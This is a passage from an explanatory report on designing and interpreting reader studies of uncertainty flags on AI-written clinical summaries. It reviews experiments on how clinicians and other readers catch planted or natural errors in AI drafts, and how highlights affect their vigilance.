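In the scribe audit, for example, the 5,898 proposed errors came from only 142 consultations. Fox and colleagues first treated each proposed error as independent and calculated a 95% confidence interval of 9.7% to 11.3% for the share that the models verified. When they resampled whole consultations instead, the interval widened to 8.9% to 12.1%. The second interval is twice as wide, which corresponds to about a quarter as many independent observations.

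For a reader study, the usual solution is a *mixed-effects model*, which estimates the effect of the flags together with the differences between readers and between errors. For the three-version design, it could take the form

log[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁F + b₂E + u + v

p is the probability that a particular clinician catches a particular error. F is 1 if the error is flagged and 0 otherwise, while E is 1 if the error is unflagged but other text in the summary is flagged. In a plain summary, both are 0. The coefficient b₁ measures the benefit of a flag and b₂ measures spillover, both in log odds. The term u is higher for clinicians who catch more errors, and v is higher for errors that are easier to catch. The model treats u and v as random draws from larger populations, so its conclusions can extend beyond these 10 clinicians and 20 errors.

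Because every clinician and every error appears in all three conditions, general differences in skill and difficulty largely cancel out when researchers compare conditions. But clinicians still vary in how they respond to flags. One may check every flag while another ignores them all. The model should therefore also allow b₁ and b₂ to differ between clinicians and between errors. Otherwise, the estimated average effect may look precise but depend heavily on who took part. With only ten clinicians, however, the model can estimate this variation only roughly.

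Even 200 truly independent encounters would be too few to rule out a modest loss of vigilance. If researchers split them equally between plain summaries and summaries with flags elsewhere, and clinicians catch about half of the errors, the 95% confidence interval for spillover extends about 14 percentage points in each direction. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of showing that detection of unflagged errors falls by no more than 5 points, when flags in fact have no effect on it. By the standard formula, each condition needs

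2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

encounters, or about 3,140 in total. That is roughly 600 hours of reviewing at one unflagged error per summary and 12,000 hours at one per 20. Comparing the same clinicians and errors across conditions can reduce these numbers, but variation in how clinicians respond to flags increases them. A margin of 10 points would need only a quarter as many encounters. Researchers with a small budget may have to accept the wider margin and say so, instead of taking the absence of a significant loss as evidence that flags are safe.

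### Sessions, fatigue and volunteers

Long sessions can make clinicians miss errors for reasons unrelated to flags. In the laboratory part of the mammography study, the radiologists read 100 cases in about three hours. Twenty summaries at 11.4 minutes each would take longer, not counting the time clinicians would spend searching the records. Dividing the summaries into at least two sessions, with a break in each, would be sensible.

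Attention can fail even when a task is short. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. A reader study with mostly correct summaries may cause similar lapses. Some would also occur at work, but a clinician who signs a few summaries between other tasks may not get as bored as one who reads 20 in a row.

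Researchers cannot eliminate fatigue, but they can avoid mistaking it for an effect of the flags. Besides balancing the order of conditions, they can randomize the order of patients within each block so that no one error always comes at the end. They should also set break times in advance and report detection by position in the session. An overall average would hide a fall in detection from 60% in the first five summaries, when clinicians are fresh, to 40% in the last five, when they are tired.

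Practice cases let clinicians learn how to open the record, edit the text and interpret a flag, but they can also change how clinicians search. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the prevalence effect, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only one increased detection of rare targets. It used short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, between longer periods of rare targets without it, and also increased false alarms. A practice session full of planted errors, with the answers shown after each, could similarly make clinicians unusually suspicious at the start of the study. Practice summaries should therefore have about the same error rate and flag precision as the main set, and researchers should exclude them from the results.

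Clinicians who volunteer may not be typical. The 31 physicians in the UC Davis pilot, for example, were early adopters of the scribe. Early adopters may trust AI drafts more than their colleagues do, or know better where the drafts go wrong, so the direction of the bias is hard to guess. Researchers can recruit across specialties and levels of experience, ask about previous use of AI, and report how many people declined.

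Participants also drop out. The UC Davis physicians agreed to rate 20 notes each but rated a median of 11, despite repeated reminders and a survey that took a median of 38 seconds. An 11-minute review is far more work. If the least patient clinicians leave early, results for later summaries will reflect only those who remain. Researchers should pay clinicians for their time and compare drop-out between groups, because flags that cause many false alarms might make people quit.

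### Compromises between realism and cost

One compromise is to seed errors in only a few of the summaries. At one serious error per five summaries, the study in the table would take 190 hours, a quarter of the time needed at the realistic rate. Some summaries could contain two errors and most none, so that clinicians can't assume the first error they find is the only one. The clean summaries would also show how often clinicians challenge correct text and how long they spend on a summary with nothing seriously wrong. But one in five is still four times the planning rate, and nobody knows how much of the prevalence effect such a study would capture.

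Researchers can measure the effect directly by varying the error rate between groups of clinicians. Each clinician should see only one rate, since habits formed at one could carry over to another. A simple design would give one group 20 errors across 20 summaries and the other 20 errors across 100 summaries. The second group would read five times as many summaries, so fatigue could explain a lower detection rate in that group.

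A better version gives both groups 40 summaries and plants the same eight test errors at the same positions. The remaining 32 summaries also contain errors for one group but are clean for the other. Comparing how well the groups detect the eight test errors then isolates the effect of the error rate. With 25 clinicians per group, each group would encounter test errors 200 times and spend 190 hours reviewing.

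This design can show whether clinicians miss more errors when errors are rare. To find out whether flags also become more or less helpful, researchers have to compare the flags' effects at the two error rates. Estimating the difference between those effects as precisely as the flags' average effect takes about four times as many encounters. Extending the trend to rates below those in the study is risky. Caruso and colleagues found that shifts in response bias grew roughly linearly with differences in prevalence, but few of their studies tested rates below 1%.

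The option that takes the least work is to plant many errors and reweight the results afterwards. Reweighting works when the study's mix of error types differs from the mix in practice. Suppose clinicians catch 80% of wrong doses and 40% of invented appointments. If the study contains equal numbers of each, the overall detection rate is 60%. If wrong doses make up only a fifth of these two types of error in practice, the reweighted rate is 48%.

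Reweighting cannot correct for a change in readers' behavior. The radiologists missed 12% of the cancers in the laboratory, where half of the mammograms showed cancer. Reweighting that result to a cancer rate of 1% would predict 12 missed cancers in 10,000 mammograms. Evans and colleagues measured a 30% miss rate in the clinic, which would mean 30 missed cancers in the same number of mammograms.

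## What studies of clinicians have found

Few experiments have given clinicians faulty AI text or advice, and most of them are small. Estimating spillover precisely would take about 3,000 encounters between clinicians and unflagged errors, but most of the studies below had a few hundred or fewer. According to *From authoring to editing*, research on AI tools in everyday use concentrates on documentation time and the burden on clinicians, and does not measure whether they catch errors in AI-written notes.

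### Faulty replies to patients

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. The physicians came from 13 sites of one hospital system in the Baltimore-Washington area. Four of the replies contained planted errors, and none were flagged. The physicians could edit each reply before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the edits had removed the errors.

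A digest of the study, PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, reports that the 20 physicians missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts on average. Each of the four faulty drafts was missed by at least 13 physicians, so the result does not depend on a single very difficult error. Only one physician addressed all four.

Biro and colleagues also report that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. In another fifth to a third of cases, then, the physician edited the message but left the error in. If the researchers had counted any edit as a detection, the detection rate would have been 55% to 65% instead of about 33%.

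Some of the planted errors were harmful omissions, which the physicians caught about as often as objective errors. There were four errors in total, though, so that comparison is based on one to three drafts of each type. This is the planted-error study that Fox and colleagues cite on omissions.

In a survey, 95% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. A hospital that relied on these ratings would have had no reason to suspect that physicians were missing two thirds of the errors.

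The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have caught more errors in drafts by a colleague. A reply to a patient is also shorter than a discharge summary, and a physician can judge much of it from general medical knowledge. For the design of a flag experiment, the study provides a baseline detection rate of about a third, which leaves room for flags to raise or lower detection.

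### Errors in draft radiology reports

Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, planted errors in longer documents. They had GPT-4 write a simulated AI draft report for each of 20 chest CT scans, based on the findings in the original report. In half of the drafts, GPT-4 also introduced one to three errors, such as a false finding or a missing one. Three readers, one board-certified radiologist and two residents, wrote final reports for all 20 scans, starting from the AI draft for some and from a standard template describing a normal chest for the others.

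The AI drafts cut the median time per report from 573 seconds with the template to 435, but the effect varied between readers. One reader's average fell from 717 to 398 seconds, while another's rose from 947 to 1,015.

An experienced radiologist who had not taken part then looked for clinically significant errors in the signed reports. There were about 8 errors in 30 reports with AI drafts (0.27 per report) and about 11 in 29 with the template (0.38 per report). The difference was not statistically significant, and Acosta and colleagues call the stable accuracy promising but say larger studies are needed. Their caution is justified, because a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated as if all the reports were independent, runs from 0.45 fewer errors per report with AI drafts to 0.23 more, which would be an increase of about 60%.

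The study also did not report how many planted errors survived. Its outcome counted errors from any source, including findings the reader overlooked on the scan. As a rough estimate, about 15 of the 30 drafts would have contained planted errors, so there were at least 15 such errors and perhaps 30. If most were clinically significant and the assessor missed few, the readers must have removed at least half, so they did better than the physicians in the messaging study.

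One likely reason is that radiologists form their own view of the scan while they write. They have the images open and would look at the lungs whatever the draft said. A clinician who signs a discharge summary has no comparable routine for rechecking the medication list.

The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in the drafts, right or wrong, to show readers what had been added to the normal template. The highlights did not signal doubt. An invented lung nodule would have been highlighted just like a real one, while a sentence that wrongly described the lungs as clear would have looked like ordinary template text. The highlighting therefore resembled a system that flags every invented finding but no missing ones. The researchers could have tested for spillover by giving some readers the same drafts without highlights and reporting the two kinds of error separately. They did neither,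 and with three readers the results would have been very imprecise.

Four of the seven researchers, including the senior author, work part-time for a company that develops AI for radiology.

### Radiologists as proofreaders

In other studies, radiologists looked for errors in human-written reports. These studies mainly compared radiologists with LLMs, but the results also show how much clinicians miss when finding errors is their only task.

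Shen and colleagues gave 12 radiologists 100 emergency reports in Chinese, half of them with planted errors. The 64 errors included omissions, wrong words, misspellings and confusions of left and right. Residents found 51.6% and 53.1% of the errors, and more experienced radiologists found between 68.8% and 93.8%. The residents found only 25% and 50% of the critical omissions.

Error detection rates also varied widely in two earlier experiments. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a study by Gertz and colleagues in which senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors planted in 200 reports, while attending radiologists and residents caught 80.0%. Shen and colleagues cite another study in which human readers found between 33% and 69% of factual errors in head CT reports.

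Detection rates are no higher for natural errors than for seeded ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, had two senior radiologists check 95,582 real reports, of which 4.6% contained an error. They then gave 300 of the faulty reports to three other radiologists, with 3 to 10 years of experience, and asked them to find and classify every error. The three identified 45% to 67% of the errors. The measure is strict because an error counted only if the radiologist also classified it correctly.

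The readers in the study by Wang and colleagues knew that their task was to find errors, and every error was visible in the report itself, for example as a contradiction between the description of the scan and the conclusion. Clinicians can miss half the errors even under these conditions, so it is hard to argue that the physicians in the messaging study did poorly only because nobody had told them to look for mistakes. The wrong apixaban dose in the invented summary would be harder to find, since the summary need not contain anything that conflicts with it.

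None of these experiments showed readers any flags. Shen and colleagues ran their LLM on 800 real reports, and 56.5% of its warnings pointed to true errors, more than twice the flag precision in the invented example. However, they did not test whether seeing the warnings helped radiologists use the reports better.

### Wrong diagnostic advice

Related experiments test whether clinicians follow bad advice from AI. The clinicians still have to decide whether to believe a fluent and plausible text, but they do not have to correct a document.

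Qazi and colleagues ran such a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and described it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. Half of them were given the advice as ChatGPT had written it. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases.

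Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each came from. The score covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Participating physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those given partly wrong advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with partly wrong advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

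These averages understate the gap between the groups on the altered cases, because they also include three cases in which both groups received the same advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, and the altered cases were of average difficulty, the group given planted errors must have scored about 62% on the altered cases to average 73.3% overall. That 62% is 23 points below the other group's score. The same calculation for the first-choice diagnosis also gives about 62%, a gap of 29 points.

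The physicians were free to ignore the advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Wrong advice could mislead only those who read it, so its effect on them was probably larger than the average across all participants.

#### Is the effect specific to AI?

According to a published reply to the trial, the result shows the effect of bad information in general, not of AI in particular. This objection has some merit because no group received the same wrong advice from a colleague or a textbook, so the trial cannot show that physicians would have resisted it from another source.

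Gaube and colleagues did make that comparison in an earlier experiment. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), they gave participants advice written by people but labeled some of it as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice significantly lowered accuracy whichever label it had, which supports the reply. Other research has had mixed results on whether people trust machines more or less than they trust other people. In one study that *Source-Dependent Deference* cites, participants penalized machine experts more heavily than human experts for the same error rate.

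The objection affects whether the effect should be called automation bias. That depends on how much checking the advice warranted, which the trial did not establish. Physicians scored high when ChatGPT's advice was unaltered. A physician who had learned to expect good advice from it might have been right to rely on it most of the time, and then been misled by errors that the researchers had planted in half of the cases.

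But it matters much less for patient safety. If a clinician signs a summary with the wrong apixaban dose, the next doctor will read the wrong dose, whether or not the clinician would have believed a junior colleague who made the same mistake. The practical difference is scale, since one AI system can supply drafts to a whole hospital.

A more serious weakness of the trial is that no group worked without advice. The control group had correct advice on all six cases, so the difference between the groups combines any harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice. The estimated scores were 85% with correct advice and 62% with wrong advice. If unaided physicians would have scored 75% on the same cases, 13 of the 23 points are harm and the other 10 are lost help. If they would have scored 62%, the wrong advice did no harm.

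*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reviews a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals, in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the level without AI. Correct recommendations greatly improved accuracy. The review also reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. This is a reason for concern about long records, where checking one sentence of a summary may take several minutes.

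#### Does experience protect clinicians?

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion* reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct so that the radiologists would trust the system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but they still rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

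As in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, the gap between right and wrong suggestions reflects both the harm from wrong suggestions and the loss of help from right ones. The run of ten correct suggestions resembles a clinician signing many good drafts before meeting a bad one, but a study that spread the errors evenly might have found less deference.

### One warning light for each recommendation

Qazi's group then tested a remedy in a 2026 trial. Seventy-two physicians worked on six vignettes with advice from an LLM, and the advice on three of them again contained planted errors. One group saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of its confidence in each recommendation, while the other saw only the recommendations. The trial's registration, which Syfrah reproduces, describes the remedy as a "dual-mechanism behavioral nudge" and names ChatGPT-5.1 as an example of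 an LLM. The nudge raised scores by 7.6 percentage points.

Of the trials with planted errors, this one comes closest to testing uncertainty flags on clinicians. Unlike the 2025 trial, it has a comparison group that received the same wrong advice without a warning. Three features of the design limit how far its findings apply to highlighted summaries.

The first is that the average covers both wrong and correct advice. With three cases of each, the overall change is

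(w + k) / 2 = 7.6

where w is the change in score on the cases with wrong advice and k the change on those with correct advice. If the nudge had no effect when the advice was correct, it raised scores on the wrong cases by 15.2 points. If it also made physicians reject good advice, so that scores on the correct cases fell by 10 points, the gain on the wrong cases was 25.2 points. The second result would mean that the nudge made physicians warier of everything, and in a hospital where most advice is correct, the losses could outweigh the gains. If 5% of recommendations were wrong, for example, a gain of 25.2 points on those and a loss of 10 on the rest would lower the average score by about 8 points.

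The nudge also combines two cues that should work differently. The benchmark accuracy is the same for every case, so it can make physicians more cautious in general but cannot help them identify which recommendation to doubt. The traffic light varies from case to case and can do both. If the benchmark figure produced the whole gain, a hospital could print it at the top of every draft without paying for a detector. Separating the cues would take four groups, and with 72 physicians each group would have only 18.

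Finally, the light gives one rating for a whole recommendation. On the invented discharge summary, a single amber light would show that something in the 20 sentences was doubtful, but the clinician would still have to find the apixaban dose. Because the light would not make any sentence look safer than the others, it could not produce the spillover that highlights may cause within a text.

A similar problem can arise between cases, however. Physicians may question a wrong recommendation less if it has a green light than if it has no light at all. This spillover would show up as a difference between the two groups' scores on such a case. Even if those scores were fully reported, the estimated difference would be imprecise. If one of the three wrong recommendations had a green light, each group would have only 36 encounters with it, one per physician. With about half of the physicians getting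 the case right, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend 23 percentage points in each direction.

### Flags on AI-written summaries

Only one study here showed clinicians flags on individual passages of AI-written medical summaries. It examined CARE, the flagging software from Bedi and colleagues. The errors were natural rather than seeded, but the study has most of the other elements of the design this report covers.

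Three clinicians each reviewed 25 documents, some of them summaries of doctor-patient conversations and the rest summaries of hospital stays. They were asked to highlight important source sentences that the summary had left out, and to edit the summary. Whether CARE's flags appeared was decided at random. Red flags marked summary sentences that the source did not seem to support, and blue flags marked source sentences that seemed important but were missing from the summary.

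#### Omissions

Assisted coverage, which counts omissions marked by either the clinician or the software, was 79.0% with flags and 50.4% without them. The flags alone covered 56.7% of the omissions, more than the clinicians did without flags.

The share of omissions that clinicians highlighted themselves rose from 50.4% to 60.3%. The p-value for this gain was 0.08 in a one-sided test, which only considers the possibility of an improvement. All three clinicians did better with flags, but the difference between the two measures was large for each of them:

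| | Own highlights, without flags | Own highlights, with flags | Assisted coverage, with flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician 1 | 70% | 71% | 84% |
| Clinician 2 | 63% | 76% | 84% |
| Clinician 3 | 20% | 33% | 68% |

Clinician 3 still missed two thirds of the omissions when flags were present, but improved the most of the three as measured by assisted coverage, from 20% to 68%.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how clinicians treated flagged and unflagged omissions. With flags present, clinicians highlighted 60.3% of all omissions. They found 22.3% without the help of a flag, which leaves 38.0% that were both flagged and highlighted. Dividing by the share of omissions in each category gives the detection rates:

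flagged: 38.0 / 56.7 ≈ 67%

unflagged: 22.3 / 43.3 ≈ 52%

Without flags, the detection rate for all omissions was 50.4%. If flagged and unflagged omissions were equally hard to find, a flag raised detection by about 17 percentage points, and spillover was close to zero. These figures are approximate because they are ratios of averages over reviews.

The assumption of equal difficulty matters more than the rounding. Suppose CARE tended to flag the harder omissions, and unaided clinicians would have found 40% of the flagged omissions and 64% of the rest. The overall rate without flags would still be 50.4%, but the benefit of a flag would be 27 points and spillover would be −12 points. If CARE flagged the easier omissions instead, spillover could be positive.

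CARE placed an average of 25.1 omission flags per review, but only 17.7% of them marked an omission according to the study's answer key, which works out to about 4 correct flags and 21 false ones. Clinicians nevertheless highlighted 52.2% of the flagged sentences, a much larger share than the answer key supported.

GPT-5 decided which omissions were real, using one human-written summary of each document as a guide to what was important. Only 15.2% of the clinicians' own highlights matched its decisions, which may reflect the answer key as much as the clinicians. Clinicians highlighted 33 sentences per review, of which five matched the key. Either they had a much broader idea of what was important, or they marked generously because the task encouraged it. Both the number of highlights and the share that matched were almost the same with and without flags. The number of correct highlights per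 review was therefore roughly the same, but the detection rates differed, which suggests that some of the apparent gain may come from differences between the documents in the two conditions.

#### Hallucinated sentences

Clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of hallucinated sentences when red flags were present and 47% when they were not. But when flags were present, they edited 51% of the flagged hallucinations and 58% of the unflagged ones. If the flags had caused the improvement by pointing to the errors, clinicians should have edited a larger share of the flagged hallucinations. Bedi and colleagues therefore do not attribute the improvement to the flags.

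One possible explanation is that clinicians were editing for reasons other than the flags. The clinician who rewrote most summaries from scratch would have changed flagged and unflagged sentences alike. The flags may also have made clinicians suspicious of the whole draft, or the pattern could be due to chance, given only 75 reviews. The study did not record whether clinicians accepted or rejected each flag, so it cannot distinguish these explanations.

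#### Time and the final text

Reviews took 11.3 minutes with flags and 11.4 without. The flags neither saved time nor slowed clinicians down, even though clinicians had 25 extra marked source sentences to consider.

The quality of the edited summaries matters most to the next doctor, but no clinician assessed it. Bedi and colleagues used GPT-5 to check 70 of the edited summaries for omissions. By that check, editing lowered the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags. So even if the flags helped clinicians notice more omissions, there is no sign that they led clinicians to add more of the missing information.

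On average, the clinicians rated their trust in the annotations 3.8 out of 5 and the helpfulness of the hallucination flags 3.7. As in the messaging study, the ratings were more favorable than the measured effect on the text. All three clinicians were co-authors of the study, which gave them more reason than most to take the flags seriously.

The clinicians saw flags from an earlier version of the software. In tests without clinicians, the published version flagged 89% to 92% of omissions, compared with 56.7% for the earlier version in the reader study. Better recall would automatically raise assisted coverage, but it would help patients only if clinicians acted on the additional flags. On long hospital records, the published version marks more than 60% of the source sentences, so a clinician who followed every flag would read most of the record.

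### Which study has which elements

The messaging study planted errors and directly checked whether they remained, but it used no flags. The CARE study tested flagged summaries but planted no errors, and its comparison of flagged with unflagged errors does not account for differences in difficulty. The 2026 trial by Qazi's group planted errors and included a comparison group without warnings, but its warnings applied to whole recommendations rather than individual passages.

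| Study | What clinicians reviewed | Planted errors | Marks on doubtful passages | Same material without marks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | AI-drafted replies to patients | Yes, in 4 of 18 | No | No marks to compare | Error removed before sending |
| Acosta and colleagues | Simulated AI drafts of radiology reports | Yes, in half of the drafts | No, marks on all abnormal findings | No, a normal template instead | All significant errors in the final report |
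| Shen and colleagues | Radiology reports written by people | Yes, 64 in 100 reports | No | No marks to compare | Errors found |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Suggested mammogram ratings | Yes, in 12 of 50 | No | No marks to compare | Correct ratings |
| Qazi and colleagues, 2025 trial | Diagnostic advice | Yes, in 3 of 6 cases for one group | No | No marks to compare | Diagnostic score |
| Qazi's group, 2026 trial | Diagnostic advice | Yes, in 3 of 6 cases | No, one light per recommendation | Yes | Score on the cases |
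| Bedi and colleagues | AI-written medical summaries | No, natural errors | Yes, in the summary and the source | Yes, but on different documents | Omissions highlighted, sentences edited |

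## What studies of other readers have found

Students, programmers and online workers have taken part in more experiments with highlighted text than clinicians have. Their tasks ranged from correcting a letter to judging medical answers. Most of these experiments measured trust or overall accuracy, and only two separately recorded how readers handled errors outside the highlights.

### Errors that a spell-checker missed

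The most direct test of spillover is a mid-2000s experiment with the spelling and grammar checker in Microsoft Word 2003, which puts colored wavy lines under suspect words. At a university in the northeastern United States, 65 students edited a business letter, 37 with the checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five errors that the checker marked, five that it missed (including "role-out" for "roll-out"), and five correct passages that it marked as wrong.

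The researchers divided the students into stronger and weaker halves by their verbal scores on admission tests. The stronger students did better on both kinds of error when the checker was off. When it was on, the weaker students caught up on the errors it marked, but the stronger students fell to the weaker students' level on the errors it missed, leaving about twice as many of those uncorrected as they did without it.

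All the students edited the same letter, so the experiment compared the same unflagged errors with and without flags elsewhere, as measuring spillover requires. If flags double the share of these errors that readers miss, from m to 2m, spillover is −m. It is −20 percentage points for a reader who would otherwise miss one error in five, and −40 for one who would miss two in five. Because the result rests on five errors in a single letter, it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

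False flags also led students in both halves to make correct text worse by following the checker's advice. For example, the checker flagged "Multiple regression was run" and suggested "regressions", then flagged "was". Uncertainty flags may cause less of this because they don't usually suggest a replacement, so a clinician who doubts a correct potassium result has to find another value before changing it.

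Missed errors could be a bigger problem in clinical summaries than in the letter, because errors in summaries often take more work to check than "role-out" does. But the students had probably used spell-checkers for years and learned to assume unmarked text is correct, a habit that clinicians new to uncertainty flags may not have yet.

### Highlights in computer code

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three short tasks, each with a faulty solution written by Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on tokens Codex had assigned a low probability, and one with highlights on tokens that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed.

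Highlighting low-probability tokens made little difference. Programmers changed 26% of these tokens when they were highlighted and 23% of the same tokens when they were not. A model may give a variable name a low probability because several other names would work equally well, so a low probability often doesn't indicate an error. A summary tool that flagged every low-probability word would have the same weakness.

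Highlights based on earlier edits worked better. Programmers changed 65% of these tokens when they were highlighted and 47% when they were not. Their code also passed more of the tests with highlights, 50% compared with 38%, but this difference was not statistically significant. The highlights were unusually accurate because the earlier programmers had worked on the same code.

At first sight, the programmers seem to have neglected the rest of the code. They left 87% of the unhighlighted tokens unchanged, compared with 79% of all tokens in code without highlights. But the second figure includes the faulty tokens that the highlights would have marked. The published rates imply that these made up about 23% of the code, and that programmers without highlights left 53.5% of them unchanged. For the remaining tokens in plain code, the share left unchanged is therefore

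(79.3 − 0.23 × 53.5) / 0.77 ≈ 87%

This is the same as with highlights, so the edits show no sign of spillover. The estimate is rough because the mix of tasks differed between conditions. Most of the unhighlighted tokens were also correct, so a programmer who left one unedited usually hadn't missed an error.

The results include one unflagged error, an omission. In a task on converting numbers to base 7, the code did not handle a special case that the tests also did not cover. Three of nine programmers with the edit-based highlights submitted code that passed the tests despite this fault, as did three of ten with the low-probability highlights and two of eleven with no highlights. These numbers are far too small to show whether the highlights mattered.

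In interviews, several programmers said they took a lack of highlights as a sign that the code was correct. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted." But they could run tests at any time, and if one failed, they would go back to the code whether or not anything was highlighted. Clinicians have no such test to alert them when they overlook an error such as a wrong apixaban dose.

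### When a highlight leads to a second look

A consumer-search experiment shows that a well-placed highlight can help considerably. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 120 online workers to choose between pairs of cars by their ratio of cargo space to length. The workers used a search tool built on GPT-3, a model now many generations old. In the last of three tasks, the tool's first answer often gave a wrong figure for cargo space.

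Without colors, 26% of the workers chose the right car in that task. The share was 53% when low-probability figures appeared in red, and 58% when the other figures also appeared in green. The colors worked mainly by prompting workers to ask again. Among those who began the last task by asking for the full comparison, 15 of 31 with colors asked a meaningful follow-up question, compared with 2 of 19 without them.

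Asking again was quick and usually solved the problem, because the researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every query in that task except the first. A clinician who doubts a flagged dose may instead have to look through days of notes. The researchers also chose a task in which the wrong figure was likely to be red. The experiment therefore shows that flagging an error can help when checking is easy, but it did not test unflagged errors, such as a wrong figure in green. Even under these favorable conditions, more than two in five workers who saw the colors chose the wrong car.

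Later work tested highlights that researchers had not deliberately placed on errors. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult yes-or-no health questions. GPT-4o-mini had answered all eight, four of them incorrectly. Participants could open the links in an answer or search the web before deciding.

Villavicencio and colleagues divided participants into four equal groups. One saw plain answers, and another saw a single uncertainty score for each answer. A third saw words shaded red, with darker shades for words to which the model had assigned lower probabilities. The last saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.

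#### Shaded words and agreement

Participants who saw shaded words agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for those who saw plain answers. Agreement rose by almost the same amount whether the AI was right (from 82.7% to 88.6%) or wrong (from 51.7% to 57.3%). Half of the answers were wrong, so the extra agreement helped accuracy about as much as it hurt, and accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

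The student experiment in *HoT* shows a stronger version of this pattern, although its highlights marked supporting facts instead of doubt. Students who saw highlights recognized 55% of wrong answers, compared with 72% for students who saw plain text. They also accepted slightly more of the right answers.

In the table, rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit and rejecting a right one counts as a false alarm. The values of d' (how well readers tell wrong answers from right ones) and c (how reluctant they are to reject an answer) are rough because they come from group averages.

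| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, plain text | 48% | 17% | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Medical questions, shaded words | 43% | 11% | 1.02 | 0.69 |
| Math and reading, plain text | 72% | 21% | 1.39 | 0.11 |
| Math and reading, highlighted facts | 55% | 16% | 1.14 | 0.45 |

In both experiments, highlights made readers more reluctant to challenge an answer. On the medical questions, their ability to tell wrong answers from right ones barely changed.

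Accepting more answers can raise readers' overall accuracy if most answers are right. At the rates from the student experiment, highlights would increase the number of correct judgments whenever fewer than about one answer in four was wrong. Students would still accept 45% of the wrong answers with highlights, compared with 28% without them. Most sentences in a clinical summary are correct, so reporting only the share of sentences judged correctly could hide a similar drop in the share of errors caught.

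Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that marks of doubt make people more willing to agree because they reassure readers about particular parts of the answer. One participant wanted to double-check when an answer contained many red words, so an answer with only a few may have looked safe. That would be a form of spillover, but participants gave each answer a single yes-or-no judgment, so the experiment cannot show which parts they trusted.

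*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers. How much text is marked, and how alarming the marks look, may determine whether readers accept or reject more answers.

#### Reasoning steps and outside checks

Participants who saw the diagram of arguments checked less than those who saw plain answers. They opened links for 32% of questions, compared with 56%, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. This looks like automation bias, and Villavicencio and colleagues warn that people may use the uncertainty display instead of checking independently.

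The search results are more favorable to the diagram. Participants who saw it searched for 16% of the questions the AI had answered correctly and 34% of those it had answered wrongly. Participants with plain answers searched for 34% overall, with no significant difference between right and wrong answers. The diagram group seems to have skipped searches mainly where the AI was right, as users of a good flag should. But they were no more accurate, and more searching would not necessarily have helped. One participant who reported carefully verifying answers on the web got only half of them right.

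The diagram also rearranged the answer, so the scores may not have caused the difference. One participant said checking had seemed unnecessary because the tool summarized all the key information. To find out whether flags alone reduce checking in a clinical summary, researchers would have to keep the layout the same and count how often clinicians open the record for flagged and unflagged sentences.

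### Highlights and trust

*Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* used material closer to a clinical summary. In two experiments, 338 business students and 563 online workers read either accurate or altered discharge instructions next to the hospital's original text. Bolding the key passages had no significant effect on trust in either experiment.

That result is not evidence against uncertainty flags, because the bold type did not signal doubt. The experiments also measured only trust. Nobody asked participants to find the alterations, and the bold type could have changed how many they noticed without changing the average trust rating.

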